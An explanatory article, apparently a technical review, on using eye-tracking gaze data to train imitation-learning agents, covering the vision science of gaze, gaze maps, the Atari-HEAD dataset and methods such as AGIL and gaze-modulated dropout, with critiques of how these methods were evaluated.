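# Human gaze as a training signal for agents that learn from demonstrations, and what it reveals about the demonstrator's goals

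## Eye movements, demonstrations and what an agent learns from them

In learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, a person shows a robot or a game-playing program how to do a task, and it learns from a recording of the demonstration. The recording usually contains camera images and the demonstrator's actions. Some researchers also use an eye tracker to estimate where the demonstrator is looking, and use the gaze data to guide training. Some of them argue that gaze also shows what the demonstrator was trying to do, which can be unclear from the movements alone.

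In an experiment reported in *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (Saran, Thomaz and colleagues, 2019), participants had to place a ladle on a table that also held two cups, a bowl and a plate. Some instructions were to put the ladle to the left of the plate, and others were to put it to the right of the bowl. The plate and the bowl stood side by side with a gap between them, so both instructions led to the same gap. A recording of the movement shows where the ladle ended up but not which object it was placed relative to. The robot doesn't need that information while the objects stay where they are, but if someone moves the bowl to the far end of the table, the two instructions call for different places, and a robot that learned only from the movement has no basis for choosing between them. The participants wore eye-tracking glasses, and on average they looked longer at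 the object named in their instruction.

Most robot recordings don't include the operator's gaze. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists timestamped observations, action commands and task conditions as the typical contents of a robot trajectory, with rewards, outcomes and operator interventions as possible extras. In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) criticize the large datasets behind recent robot models for recording what the operator did but not where the operator looked.

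### How the eyes sample a scene

People see fine detail only with the fovea, a small part of the retina that covers roughly the central 2° of the visual field. *Perception and Action in Sports* gives a thumbnail at arm's length as a rule of thumb for the size of this area. Sharpness falls off gradually away from the center, so people have to move their eyes to see detail elsewhere.

The eyes usually move in saccades, fast jumps from one place to another. People make about three a second, according to *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*. A saccade generally lasts 20 to 50 milliseconds and can reach 500° per second, and the visual system largely suppresses its input during it. Useful information therefore arrives during fixations, the pauses between saccades, which typically last 100 to 500 milliseconds. The sequence of someone's fixations roughly shows where they took in detail, and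 in what order. The main exception is smooth pursuit, a slower movement that keeps a moving object on the fovea. It matters when the person has to follow a ball in a video game or a robot's gripper.

The definitions of fixation and saccade are not fully settled. *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?*, a survey of 124 researchers, cites descriptions from the literature, some defining a saccade by its speed and others by its purpose, which is to bring a point of interest into view. In practice, software identifies fixations, and Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) warn in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* that changing the software's settings can alter both the number of fixations and their length. A report that someone fixated the plate for 400 milliseconds therefore depends partly on those settings.

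A harder problem is that people can attend to things without looking at them, which psychologists call covert attention. In *Imaging the spatiotemporal dynamics of covert attention with a pupillometric probing paradigm*, Naber, Savva and colleagues (2026) tracked this kind of attention while participants kept their eyes on the centre of a screen and a cue indicated which of four surrounding symbols to attend to next. The experimenters flashed a spot somewhere on the screen and measured how much the pupil shrank, since it shrinks more when the spot lands where the person is attending. By their rough estimate, attention began to shift about 120 milliseconds after the cue and reached the new symbol at about 280, having crossed some 11° of the visual field. The eyes moved by less than 0.3°, so a gaze record would show a person staring at the middle of the screen.

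That is a laboratory task in which people are told to keep their eyes still. Hooge and colleagues quote the psychologist Keith Rayner's view that, in the tasks he was discussing, attention is most of the time either where the eyes are or has just moved to where they will look next. Someone who is free to look around while pouring or driving will mostly look at what they need.

Gaze is decent but noisy evidence of what mattered to the demonstrator, and a lack of gaze is rather weak evidence that something did not matter. Saran and Short (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, describe a person's looking at something as sufficient but not necessary for it to be important. They seem right that it is not necessary, since a driver can keep track of a car at the edge of vision without looking straight at it. But "sufficient" is too strong. *Where Do Humans Look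 When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) found that some demonstration devices shift people's gaze towards monitoring the controls, and those looks may have more to do with the difficulty of steering the robot than with the task. People also look longer at things that are cluttered, faint or hard to understand, as Hooge and colleagues point out, so a long look is poor evidence of interest.

### Copying actions and inferring rewards

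What an agent learns in the end is a policy, a function that maps what it observes to what it does. The most direct way to get one from a demonstration is behavioural cloning, which treats the recording as a set of worked examples. Each of the $M$ examples pairs an observation $s_j$ with the action $a_j$ that the demonstrator took. Training looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ that make the average mismatch as small as possible:

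$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j, f(s_j, \theta)\big)$$

Here $f(s_j, \theta)$ is the policy's output and $\ell$ is the loss on a single example. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the standard choices for $\ell$. When actions are continuous, such as the position of an arm, $\ell$ is the squared distance between the demonstrated and predicted actions, $\lVert a - f(s,\theta) \rVert^2$. When actions come from a fixed list, such as the buttons of a game controller, the policy outputs a probability for each, and the loss is $-\ln \pi(a \mid s, \theta)$, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's action. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1.

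In the ladle example, this loss cannot distinguish "left of the plate" from "right of the bowl", because both predict the same position on the demonstrated table. A thousand more demonstrations on the same table would not separate them. Behavioural cloning has another well-known weakness, covariate shift. The policy makes a small error, which takes it to a state that the demonstrator rarely or never visited. With few examples to go on there, it makes a larger error, and the errors compound.

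Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that best explains a demonstrator's behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of learning from an expert's routes through a city. Behavioural cloning might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to identify the key features of the routes, which should generalise better.

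Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward already given, and the agent learns a policy that collects as much of it as possible.

### Causal confusion

An imitator can also fit the demonstrations by relying on the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two neural networks that learn to drive by behavioural cloning. Network A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both networks reach a low training loss, but on the road B drives well and A does not, because A has learned to brake only when the light is on. That rule fits the recordings almost perfectly but fails once A is in control, because the light doesn't come on until the brake is pressed.

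Causal confusion is an imitator's reliance on a cue that accompanies the demonstrator's action but does not cause it. De Haan and colleagues explain it by dividing the contents of an observation into causes, which influence what the expert does, and nuisance variables, which do not. What a driver saw and did a moment ago affects both the current view of the road and the dashboard's brake light, so the light correlates with braking even though it does not influence the driver. This correlation holds while the expert drives but can break when the imitator takes over.

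Testing the policy on more recordings of the expert will not expose the fault, because the misleading cue is just as reliable in them. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in which some policies also received the car's recent positions. These policies predicted held-out demonstrations better than those without the history (perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But they drove worse, averaging 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the spread was wide in both groups.

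Gaze may help an agent learn which cues a demonstrator acted on, but it does not identify them reliably. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian has probably looked at the pedestrian and probably not at the brake light on the dashboard, so a training method that favours the places the driver looked at should push the network towards the right cue. Saran and Short report some success with this in video games. However, drivers also check the speedometer, which may be right beside the light, and they can notice a pedestrian without looking straight at one.

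### Target, goal and reward

Papers on gaze often speak of "intent" or "intention", and the words cover at least three different things.

The target is the object that an action is directed at. For the ladle, the target is the plate or the bowl, whichever the person was placing it against. The goal is the outcome the person wants, such as the ladle ending up to the left of the plate. The reward is a function that scores every possible outcome. It has to include details that the goal leaves out, such as how much worse it is to miss the spot by ten centimetres than by two, or whether knocking over the bowl is worse than either.

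Knowing one of these does not settle the next. Even if an eye tracker shows beyond doubt that the target was the plate, the person might have wanted the ladle to the left of the plate, near it on any side, or just within reach of whoever sits there. Similarly, someone who reaches for a cup may want to drink from it or wash it.

Inferring a reward from behaviour raises a formal version of the same difficulty. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that infinitely many reward functions may fit any policy observed in a fixed environment. A reward that gives every action the same score makes all behaviour optimal. Rescaling a reward doesn't change which actions are best. Two rewards that differ in substance can also make the same actions optimal in the one setting where anyone watched, as with the two ladle instructions. Gaze can at best help with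 this last kind of ambiguity, since where people look can't fix the scale of a reward. An experiment in which gaze picks out the right object is therefore evidence about targets, but whether it is also evidence about goals or rewards depends on how many of them the experiment allowed.

### Three claims about gaze

In the abstract of *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Pani and Yang (2026) claim that gaze encodes intent, that training with it improves results on manipulation benchmarks by 4–12%, and that the trained model's attention is interpretable in a way that enhances trust. The models are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Any one of these claims could be true even if the other two were false.

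Gaze can improve learning without revealing anyone's goal. Pani and Yang used no eye tracker. They ran a gaze predictor, a network trained on other people's gaze, over the images in existing robot datasets, so their improvement did not come from a record of what these demonstrators had in mind. Pani, Yuan and colleagues later compared predicted and recorded gaze on six real-robot tasks. Average success was 59.5% without gaze, 67.2% when they trained the policy's attention towards the output of an off-the-shelf estimator, and 73.5% when they used the operators' own recorded gaze. A little over half of the 14-point gain therefore required no information about where the operator had looked. The rest may come from information about what the operator was trying to do, or simply from a more accurate map of where the useful objects are, and the success rates are consistent with either explanation.

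Gaze could also reveal the goal without helping the agent learn. A robot that already has the written instruction "place the ladle to the left of the plate" gains little from a signal that points to the plate. A robot that will only work at the table in the demonstration doesn't need to know which object mattered. Even useful information can lower performance if the training method handles it badly. When Pani, Yuan and colleagues gave the same recorded gaze far too much weight in training, average success fell to 38%, well below that of the policy that had no gaze.

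Training a network to match its internal attention to human gaze does not necessarily make its decisions easier to interpret. Its attention maps will look human because the training rewarded that, but its actions may not depend on the places the maps highlight. A policy could attend to the plate, as trained, and still choose its movements from some other feature of the scene. To find out, an experimenter has to alter the plate in the image and see whether the movement changes.

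Gaze data could also help people understand an agent without improving it. For the network that brakes only when the dashboard light is on, an accurate map of what drives its decisions would highlight the light, while a record of the human driver's gaze would highlight the pedestrian. An engineer who compared the two would see the fault, but the comparison would not improve the network's driving or show where the driver was going.

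## Recording gaze and turning it into a training target

An eye tracker films the eyes, and software estimates from the images where the person is looking. Eyes differ, so a session begins with calibration, in which the person looks at a few points in known positions and the software adjusts its estimates to fit them. Pani and colleagues used five points on the operator's screen and recalibrated whenever the participant or the day changed. The glasses in the ladle experiment needed only one target, the centre of a printed card, but Saran and colleagues still could not calibrate them well for two of their 20 participants. After dropping noisy and incomplete recordings, they had 16 people left for each task.

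The tracker records gaze position at a fixed rate. Those glasses recorded it 50 times a second, Pani and colleagues' screen-based tracker 300 times, and the laboratory tracker behind the Atari data described below 1,000 times. The rate matters most for saccades. At 50 samples a second, a saccade of 20 to 50 milliseconds leaves at most three samples, and its calculated speed is too low. According to *GraFIX*, which presents a tool for cleaning eye-tracking data, trackers at 60 samples a second or fewer miss saccades smaller than 10°, and the software then merges the fixations on either side into one long fixation. This makes fixation counts unreliable but does less harm to a map of where someone looked, because the gaze points are still in the right places.

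The gaze, camera images and actions come from separate devices running at different rates, so their recordings have to be aligned in time. In Pani and colleagues' system, one electrical pulse starts the gaze recording and the robot's log together, and another stops them. The computers keep their clocks synchronised during recording, and a program afterwards assigns each gaze sample to the nearest camera frame. This shows which image the person was looking at and where in it they looked. It is harder to establish which look led to which action, because people act on what they saw a moment earlier.

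### Separating fixations from saccades

The usual way to find saccades is by speed. If the tracker takes $f$ samples a second and $g_t$ is the gaze point in sample $t$, the speed of the eye is roughly

$$v_t = f \cdot \angle(g_t, g_{t-1})$$

where $\angle$ is the visual angle between two successive points. Samples above a threshold belong to a saccade, and the stretches between saccades count as fixations. *How low can you go?*, a study of sampling rates in reading research, gives the default settings of the EyeLink, a widely used laboratory tracker: a speed of 30° per second, an acceleration of 8,000° per second squared and a movement of at least 0.1°. At 1,000 samples a second, 30° per second is a shift of only 0.03° from one sample to the next. The threshold is partly a convention. *Is human classification by experienced untrained observers a gold standard* worked out the thresholds implied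 by the judgements of 12 people who marked fixations by eye, and for eight of them they were below 20° per second.

Saran and colleagues identified fixations by speed, position and duration, criteria from the taxonomy in Salvucci and Goldberg's *Identifying fixations and saccades in eye-tracking protocols* (2000). They first removed the very fast eye movements. They then counted a fixation on an object if its colour filled most of the circle within 100 pixels of the gaze point for more than 100 milliseconds. This produces a list of objects rather than a map. The method worked because the objects on their table all had very different colours, which is rarely true of objects in a kitchen.

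Pani and colleagues skipped this step. They kept the whole gaze stream, including the quick shifts around a grasp, and averaged over a short window to smooth out the jitter. This seems reasonable for a gaze map, because at about three saccades a second, the eyes spend between 6% and 15% of the time making saccades, so most samples come from fixations.

### From gaze points to a gaze map

A gaze point is a single pair of coordinates, and a network can't learn much from being told that one pixel mattered and its neighbours did not. Researchers therefore place a Gaussian, a smooth round bump, at each gaze point $g_n$, add the bumps together and divide by the total:

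$$H(x) = \sum_n \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-g_n\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad G(x) = \frac{H(x)}{\sum_{x'} H(x')}$$

The values of $G$ add up to 1, so it can serve as a probability distribution over places in the image.

The width $\sigma$ is usually one degree of visual angle. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, justify this choice because one degree is roughly the size of the fovea, so the bump covers what the person could see sharply, and because it allows for the tracker's measurement error. They add that smoothing helps when there are few observers, since it fills in places where more observers would probably have looked. But one degree is based on the viewer's eye, not the size of the objects, so the bump may cover only part of a cup when an operator sits close to a screen, and both the cup and the plate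 beside it when the operator sits further back.

Many recent robot policies cut each image into square patches and attend to patches rather than pixels. For these policies, Pani and colleagues sum the gaze map within each patch, and the gaze loss compares these sums with the policy's attention across the patches.

### The Atari-HEAD dataset

In *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2020) recorded four amateur players on 20 Atari video games. The dataset holds 117.07 hours of play, with 7,937,159 actions and 328,870,044 usable gaze samples, or about 41 samples per action. For every frame, it stores the image, the key pressed, the player's decision time, all gaze positions during that time and the game reward. Players sat 78.7 cm from a screen 64.6 cm wide, which took up 44.6° of their visual field. Most sessions lasted 15 minutes, and players rested for at least as long afterwards. They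 calibrated the eye tracker on 16 points at the start and looked at the same points again at the end, when the average error was 0.40°, or 0.56 cm on the screen.

The dataset is unusual for its speed of play. Atari games normally run at 60 frames a second in this kind of research, but here the game paused at each frame until the player pressed a key, and ran at 20 frames a second while the player held a key down. Zhang and colleagues call this semi-frame-by-frame play.

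Two games illustrate the problem with playing at full speed. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to catch a ball, one player needed to go left and pressed the key 287 milliseconds later. By then the game had advanced 17 frames, so the recording paired "left" with the wrong image, and the player lost a life. In Freeway, a player steering a chicken across the road was looking at a red car, and 205 milliseconds later a pink car hit the chicken. That was too little time for the player to move their eyes and respond.

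Pausing also lets players look at everything they need to before deciding. In Frostbite, played in the slower mode, one simple screen took a single fixation and 217 milliseconds, while a complicated one took a series of fixations and 1,158 milliseconds. At full speed, nearly 70 frames would have passed in that longer time. In sessions of up to two hours under these conditions, players' scores matched or beat the recognised world records in eight of the games.

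The slower mode probably fixed less of the mismatch between frames and actions than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they write that it ensures a match at every step. At 20 frames a second, 7.9 million frames take about 110 hours, so pauses can account for only about seven of the 117 hours. Players seem to have spent most of the time holding a key down while the game ran continuously. Zhang and colleagues put human reaction time at 250 to 300 milliseconds, which is still five or six frames at that speed.

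Slow play may also change where people look. Players can look directly at each enemy in turn, whereas at full speed they would have to watch most of them with peripheral vision. This may help in training an agent, because the gaze record captures some attention that would be covert at full speed. But it makes the data weaker evidence of where people look at a normal pace, and it is hard to say how large the difference is without recordings of the same players at both speeds.

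### Predicting gaze where nobody looked

Recorded gaze exists only for frames that a person saw. A trained agent playing on its own soon reaches screens that no human player visited, because of covariate shift, and it has no live gaze data. It therefore needs a gaze predictor if its input includes a gaze map, but not if it uses gaze only in its training loss.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of the 20 games. Its input is a stack of four consecutive greyscale frames, since a single frame does not show which way a bullet is flying. Three convolutional layers condense the stack into a small grid of features, and three deconvolutional layers expand the grid back into a map of where the player is likely to look. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly the predicted map $P$ accounts for the recorded map $Q$:

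$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\Vert\, P) = \sum_{x} Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

The sum runs over the pixels $x$, and Zhang and colleagues include a tiny constant so that a zero in $P$ does not make the result infinite. The penalty is largest where the player looked but the predictor assigned almost no probability.

Zhang and colleagues trained the predictor on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%. They advise users of the dataset to split it before shuffling, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and shuffling first would put near-copies of the test frames into the training set.

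They compared the predictor with two simpler methods. Bottom-up saliency picks out visually conspicuous areas, using features such as intensity and orientation, and optical flow picks out movement. The table averages the game-by-game results in the paper's preprint, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019).

| Method | AUC (chance 0.5) | Correlation with recorded map (chance 0) | KL divergence (chance 6.1, lower is better) |
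|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze predictor | 0.971 | 0.58 | 1.32 |
| Optical flow | 0.694 | 0.14 | 11.14 |
| Bottom-up saliency | 0.498 | −0.01 | 4.38 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a map gives a higher value to a place where the person looked than to one where they did not. The predictor's AUC was above 0.94 on every game, from 0.945 on Ms. Pac-Man to 0.988 on the driving game Enduro. Bottom-up saliency was no better than chance on average, so what stands out on an Atari screen is a poor guide to where a player will look. Motion is a better guide by AUC, but its KL divergence is worse than chance. An optical flow map is close to zero wherever nothing moves, and KL divergence becomes very large when a map is close to zero where the player looked.

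An AUC of 0.971 can make the predicted gaze maps seem more accurate than they are. Bylinskii and colleagues show that low values in places where nobody looked barely affect the measure, so a fairly blurred map can still score well. On their set of photographs, a map that always predicted the centre scored 0.78. The Atari comparison has no equivalent baseline, such as the average gaze map for each game, which might score very well in a game where the action stays in one part of the screen. The correlation of 0.58 better shows how far the predicted maps differ from the recorded ones. Even a perfect predictor could not reach 1, though, because people don't look at exactly the same place every time they see the same screen.

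The design came from an earlier project with a smaller dataset of eight games and three players. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *AGIL*, found that one 15-minute session was enough to train a gaze predictor with an AUC above 0.94 on seven of the games and above 0.88 on Ms. Pac-Man. Adding optical flow to the input helped a little, mostly in Venture, where the monsters' speed matters, but bottom-up saliency did not help overall.

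They also argue that predicted gaze may be a better training signal than recorded gaze. A recorded gaze point is in one place, while a player may be attending to several objects, and a predicted gaze map can have a peak at each. Prediction also averages out the noise in individual looks. This is plausible for teaching an agent which kinds of object matter in a game. In Pani and colleagues' robot tasks, recorded gaze did better, but the predicted gaze came from an off-the-shelf estimator not trained on their operators, so the comparison does not settle which signal is better.

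Averaging makes it harder to learn what a particular demonstrator was trying to do, because it removes the differences between individual looks. These predictors take only the image as input, so for the table with the ladle, one would produce the same map whether the person had been told "left of the plate" or "right of the bowl". To preserve the distinction between the two demonstrations, the predictor would need another input that differs between them, such as the instruction.

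The accuracy figures also cover only screens that human players reached. An agent that plays badly will reach stranger screens, and the predictor may be least accurate on those, where the agent most needs help.

### Adding gaze from neighbouring frames

Another way to get more than one bump onto a map is to borrow gaze from the frames just before and after. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, do this for a method that uses gaze only during training, to keep an agent from relying on misleading cues. For frame $i$ their mask is

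$$\bar g_i = \sum_{j=-k}^{k} \alpha^{|j|}\; \mathcal N\!\big([x_{i+j},\,y_{i+j}],\; \gamma^2\beta^{-2|j|} I\big)$$

Here $(x_{i+j}, y_{i+j})$ is the gaze point $j$ frames from frame $i$, $\mathcal N$ is a Gaussian centred on it, and $k$ is how many frames the window extends in each direction. The weight $\alpha^{|j|}$ shrinks with distance in time. The basic width $\gamma$, set by hand, again represents the fovea and the tracker's error, and dividing it by $\beta^{|j|}$ makes the Gaussians for more distant frames wider. A final rescaling makes the mask run from 0 to 1. The Atari experiments used $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 15$.

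The target includes past gaze because people remember what they have just looked at and act on it. The bumps for past gaze fade and widen because the object may since have moved or stopped mattering. The target also includes future gaze because the eyes often land on something shortly before it becomes important. An agent could not use future gaze while playing, but the whole recording is available during training.

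Suppose the window covers five frames, so $k = 2$. If the player looks steadily at one spot throughout, the weights there add up to

$$0.49 + 0.7 + 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 3.38$$

A glance that lasts only for the current frame gets a weight of 1, so the steady fixation counts about 3.4 times as much. The Gaussians also widen by 1% per frame, which lowers the ratio to about 3.3 at their centre. Longer windows increase the ratio, but with $\alpha = 0.7$ it stays below 5.7.

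Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that saccades tend to disappear from the mask for this reason, so they have no separate step to remove them. That is only partly true with a window this short. If the current frame's gaze point falls in mid-jump, with two frames of fixation before it and two frames of fixation somewhere else after it, each fixation gets a weight of 0.7 + 0.49 = 1.19 and the point in between gets 1, making it nearly as bright as the places where the player was looking. The point would be fainter in the masks for the neighbouring frames, and frames recorded in mid-jump should be a small minority, so the damage is probably limited.

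The window corrects only slightly for the delay between looking and acting. It reaches back two frames, which is 100 to 200 milliseconds at the 10 to 20 frames a second the players chose, somewhat less than a typical reaction time.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of their own data on 15 games because behavioural cloning had done poorly for them on Atari-HEAD. They suggest that the Atari-HEAD players may not have been good enough. That seems inconsistent with the players' scores. In 15-minute sessions of Breakout, they averaged about 440 points, while the best human score in the earlier datasets that Zhang and colleagues list was 79. Reaction delay might explain some of the poor cloning results, although it would affect the newer recordings too.

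### What else gets into the map

Tracker noise is a small problem in a good laboratory. The Atari-HEAD error of 0.56 cm is about one pixel when the screen is scaled down to the 84 × 84 image that these networks typically receive. Blinks and looks away from the screen are a bigger problem. In the smaller dataset behind AGIL, Zhang and colleagues discarded 5.04% of frames because they had no valid gaze. Someone moving around a room in eye-tracking glasses will usually give worse data than someone sitting still in front of a monitor.

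The small number of people is more worrying. Four players produced all of Atari-HEAD, and its eight million actions do not make up for that if each player has their own habits of looking. In AGIL, predictors trained on one session from one player had an average correlation of 0.478 with new recordings of the same player and 0.387 with recordings of the others. In the worst case, on Breakout, the correlation fell by 0.419. Three players are too few to show how typical such differences are, but a map learned from a handful of people will contain some of their quirks along with what the task requires. Pani and colleagues used 20 operators, which is an improvement.

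No filter removes a steady look at something irrelevant. *Gaze2Act* (2026), which describes a robot that uses a user's live gaze to infer which object to handle, lists drifting or exploratory gaze among the system's limitations. If a person rests their eyes on the bowl while wondering what to do next, that look passes every speed and duration test for a fixation. It gets the same Gaussian as a look that guided the hand, and the time-smoothed mask grows brighter at that spot the longer the look lasts.

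## Using gaze to filter what the agent sees

The most direct way to use a gaze map is to change the policy's input by dimming, blurring or cutting away the parts of the image where the demonstrator did not look. But most of these methods have to run a gaze predictor at deployment, and they perform worse when its predictions are wrong.

### AGIL's masked image

AGIL gives the policy each game frame twice. Zhang and colleagues first train the gaze predictor, then run it to get a gaze map $G$ for the frame $I$. They multiply the frame by the map, pixel by pixel, so that it stays bright where a player would probably look and goes dark elsewhere. One channel of three convolutional layers processes the original frame, another processes the masked frame, and the network averages their outputs:

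$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f_1(I) + f_2(I \odot G)\big]$$

The network uses $z$ to compute a probability for each of 18 actions, and the training is ordinary behavioural cloning. Nobody needs to wear an eye tracker while the agent plays, but the gaze predictor has to run on every frame.

Zhang and colleagues kept the original frame because people act partly on what they remember. A player who checked an enemy's position half a second ago may now be looking elsewhere, and a masked frame alone would hide that enemy.

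The masked channel helped most in games where the player has several things to do at once. The share of human actions that the network predicted correctly rose from 46.0% to 61.6% in Seaquest and from 54.6% to 70.6% in Ms. Pac-Man. The channel made no real difference in Freeway or River Raid. Zhang and colleagues also tried blurring the frame around the player's recorded gaze, to imitate what the retina receives. That helped less, raising accuracy to 51.4% in Seaquest and 65.1% in Ms. Pac-Man. But this version changed both the filter (a blur instead of a mask) and the gaze data (recorded instead of predicted), so it is not clear which change mattered.

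Scores rose on all eight games, by between 3.4% on Freeway and 1,144% on Breakout, where the average went from 1.6 points to 19.9. The mean gain is 198%, or 63% without Breakout. For the larger Atari-HEAD dataset, *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (Thammineni, Manjunatha and Esfahani, 2020) cites the usual figure, a 115% increase in game performance, from the dataset's paper. I would not put much weight on these percentages, because a few extra points make a large percentage gain when the baseline is close to zero.

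### How much of the gain comes from gaze

AGIL's extra channel also adds parameters, and a bigger network might play better regardless of what the second channel contains. Saran, Short and colleagues tested this by retraining AGIL on 20 Atari games with the plain image in both channels. The table shows the gain in score over behavioural cloning. They reported the means, and the medians are calculated from their game-by-game results.

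| Training data per game | Plain image twice, mean | AGIL, mean | Plain image twice, median | AGIL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.0% | 10.1% | 0% | 8% |
| 300 minutes | 28.4% | 52.3% | 14% | 9% |

With 300 minutes of data, the network without gaze had more than half of AGIL's mean gain. Its median gain was higher than AGIL's, and it scored higher on ten games, while AGIL scored higher on nine and they tied on one. AGIL's mean gain was larger because it improved greatly on a few games, such as Venture, where the score rose from 73 to 330. With 15 minutes of data, the extra parameters made almost no difference on average, so the gaze map probably accounts for more of AGIL's gain, but that gain was small.

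This control does not account for the information about movement that the mask can carry. AGIL's policy receives a single frame and would otherwise lack this information, while its gaze predictor receives four frames. In Breakout, for example, the predicted gaze may well differ depending on whether the ball is rising or falling. A fairer test would give the plain network four frames as well.

The results also vary a lot between experiments. AGIL averaged 19.9 points on Breakout in the original paper, 3.6 in Saran, Short and colleagues' test with 300 minutes of data, and 7.3 in Thammineni and colleagues' test.

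### Gaze-modulated dropout

Dropout is a standard training technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal features to zero at each step, so that the network does not rely on any one of them. In *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) made the chance of dropping a feature depend on gaze. They argue that gaze works more like a filter than an extra source of information, and that a separate gaze input wastes parameters because most of a gaze map is close to zero.

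Their method resizes the gaze map to match the grid of features and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. If $\hat G_{ij}$ is its value at position $(i,j)$ and $p$ is the highest dropout probability, the chance of keeping the feature there is

$$K_{ij} = (1-p) + p\,\hat G_{ij}$$

With the paper's setting of $p = 0.7$, the network always keeps features at the peak of the gaze map during training and keeps those far from it 30% of the time. At deployment, the network multiplies each feature by $K_{ij}$ instead of dropping features at random, so distant features remain at 30% of their strength. The method adds no parameters to the policy, but it still needs a gaze predictor.

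Chen and colleagues tested gaze-modulated dropout on steering in a driving simulator. They trained on two tracks and tested on those two and three new ones. It made little difference on the familiar tracks. On the new ones, steering error was 28.3% lower than with ordinary dropout when they used the driver's recorded gaze, and 23.5% lower when they used predicted gaze. Because drivers look mostly at the middle of the road, they also tried a fixed map that peaked at the centre of the image. Both recorded and predicted gaze gave lower error than the fixed map on the new tracks, which suggests that the predictor had learned something more useful than a general tendency to look ahead.

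The network also drove better when it controlled the car. With other cars on the road, it went 0.61 km between infractions, such as collisions or leaving the lane, compared with 0.40 km for ordinary dropout. It completed 88.9% of overtaking manoeuvres, compared with 67.6% for ordinary dropout. Chen and colleagues give no driving results for the central bump, so some of this improvement could come simply from suppressing the edges of the image.

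Saran, Short and colleagues tried the method on Atari, with agents that learned from recorded frames without the players' actions. It raised scores by an average of 133% with 15 minutes of data and 212% with 300 minutes, though about half of the 212% came from one game, Centipede. They also trained agents with their own gaze-based method, but replaced the gaze map with a map of what was moving on the screen. Those agents gained 134% and 213%. The two sets of agents differed in method as well as in map, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the map, but much of the benefit in these games may come from highlighting whatever moves.

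### Using gaze only some of the time

Not every look matters for the next action, so Thammineni and colleagues added a gating network that controls whether the policy receives the gaze map for each frame. The gate outputs 1 or 0, and the network multiplies the predicted map by that number. When the gate is closed (0), the policy has only features computed from the game frames. The gate's starting value is negative, which means closed, so the network has to learn to open it.

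In a sample of Breakout play, the gate was closed while the ball moved away from the paddle and open while it came back, which is when the player has to act. The gate was open for 37% of frames in Asterix and 7% in Seaquest.

The gated network scored higher than AGIL on five of six games and about the same on Breakout. In Asterix, it averaged 608 points, against 410 for AGIL and 247 for behavioural cloning. It also beat a version whose gate opened at random, which averaged 408. This is some evidence that the network learned useful times to open the gate. However, the random gate was open about half the time, more often than any of the learned ones, and it kept switching at random during play, which could hurt performance by itself. A version with the gate always open would have been a better control.

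In Thammineni and colleagues' network, the policy takes its image features from layers that they first trained to predict gaze, so gaze has shaped those features even when the gate is closed. The network with a closed gate is therefore not quite equivalent to behavioural cloning, although they say it is. The gaze-trained features may help explain why the network scored 305 on Seaquest, against 104 for behavioural cloning, while using the gaze map in so few frames. The gaze predictor's layers also have to run on every frame, even when the policy doesn't use the map.

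### An extra channel, from clicks

*ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024) compared several ways of adding a map of important areas to an agent's input. Other papers often cite it alongside gaze methods, but it did not use an eye tracker. An annotator clicked on the pixels in still images that seemed relevant to the task, such as those on a drawer handle, and the software placed a Gaussian at each click. Liang and colleagues then trained a predictor to produce such maps for new images. Clicks record what someone judges to be relevant when asked, so they exclude stray glances but also miss anything that people use without realising it.

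They tested the maps on four simulated robot tasks, with agents that learned by reinforcement learning. The success rates for agents with a convolutional network were:

| Input | Average success |
|---|---|
| Map alone | 5% |
| Image multiplied by the map | 36% |
| Plain image | 46% |
| Image with the map as a fourth channel | 58% |

Masking the image without keeping the original did worse than using no map, which supports Zhang and colleagues' decision to keep the unmasked frame. Adding the map as a fourth channel leaves the image intact and lets the network learn how much to rely on the map. The 12-point gain is uncertain, however, because most of it came from the drawer task, where success rose from 18% to 48%, and each result is an average over only three training runs.

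Liang and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit remains without a map at deployment. They pretrained a second type of network, a transformer, to fill in hidden parts of images and maps, then trained the agent on its features. The success rate was 48% with pretraining on images alone, 57% when maps were used only in pretraining, and 65% when they were also used at deployment. About half of the gain therefore remained without a predictor at deployment.

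### Cropping and two-resolution vision

Robot cameras often record far more detail than the policy receives, because the software shrinks each image to save computation. Dimming part of the shrunken image can only remove more detail, but cropping the original before shrinking it can preserve detail in the area that matters.

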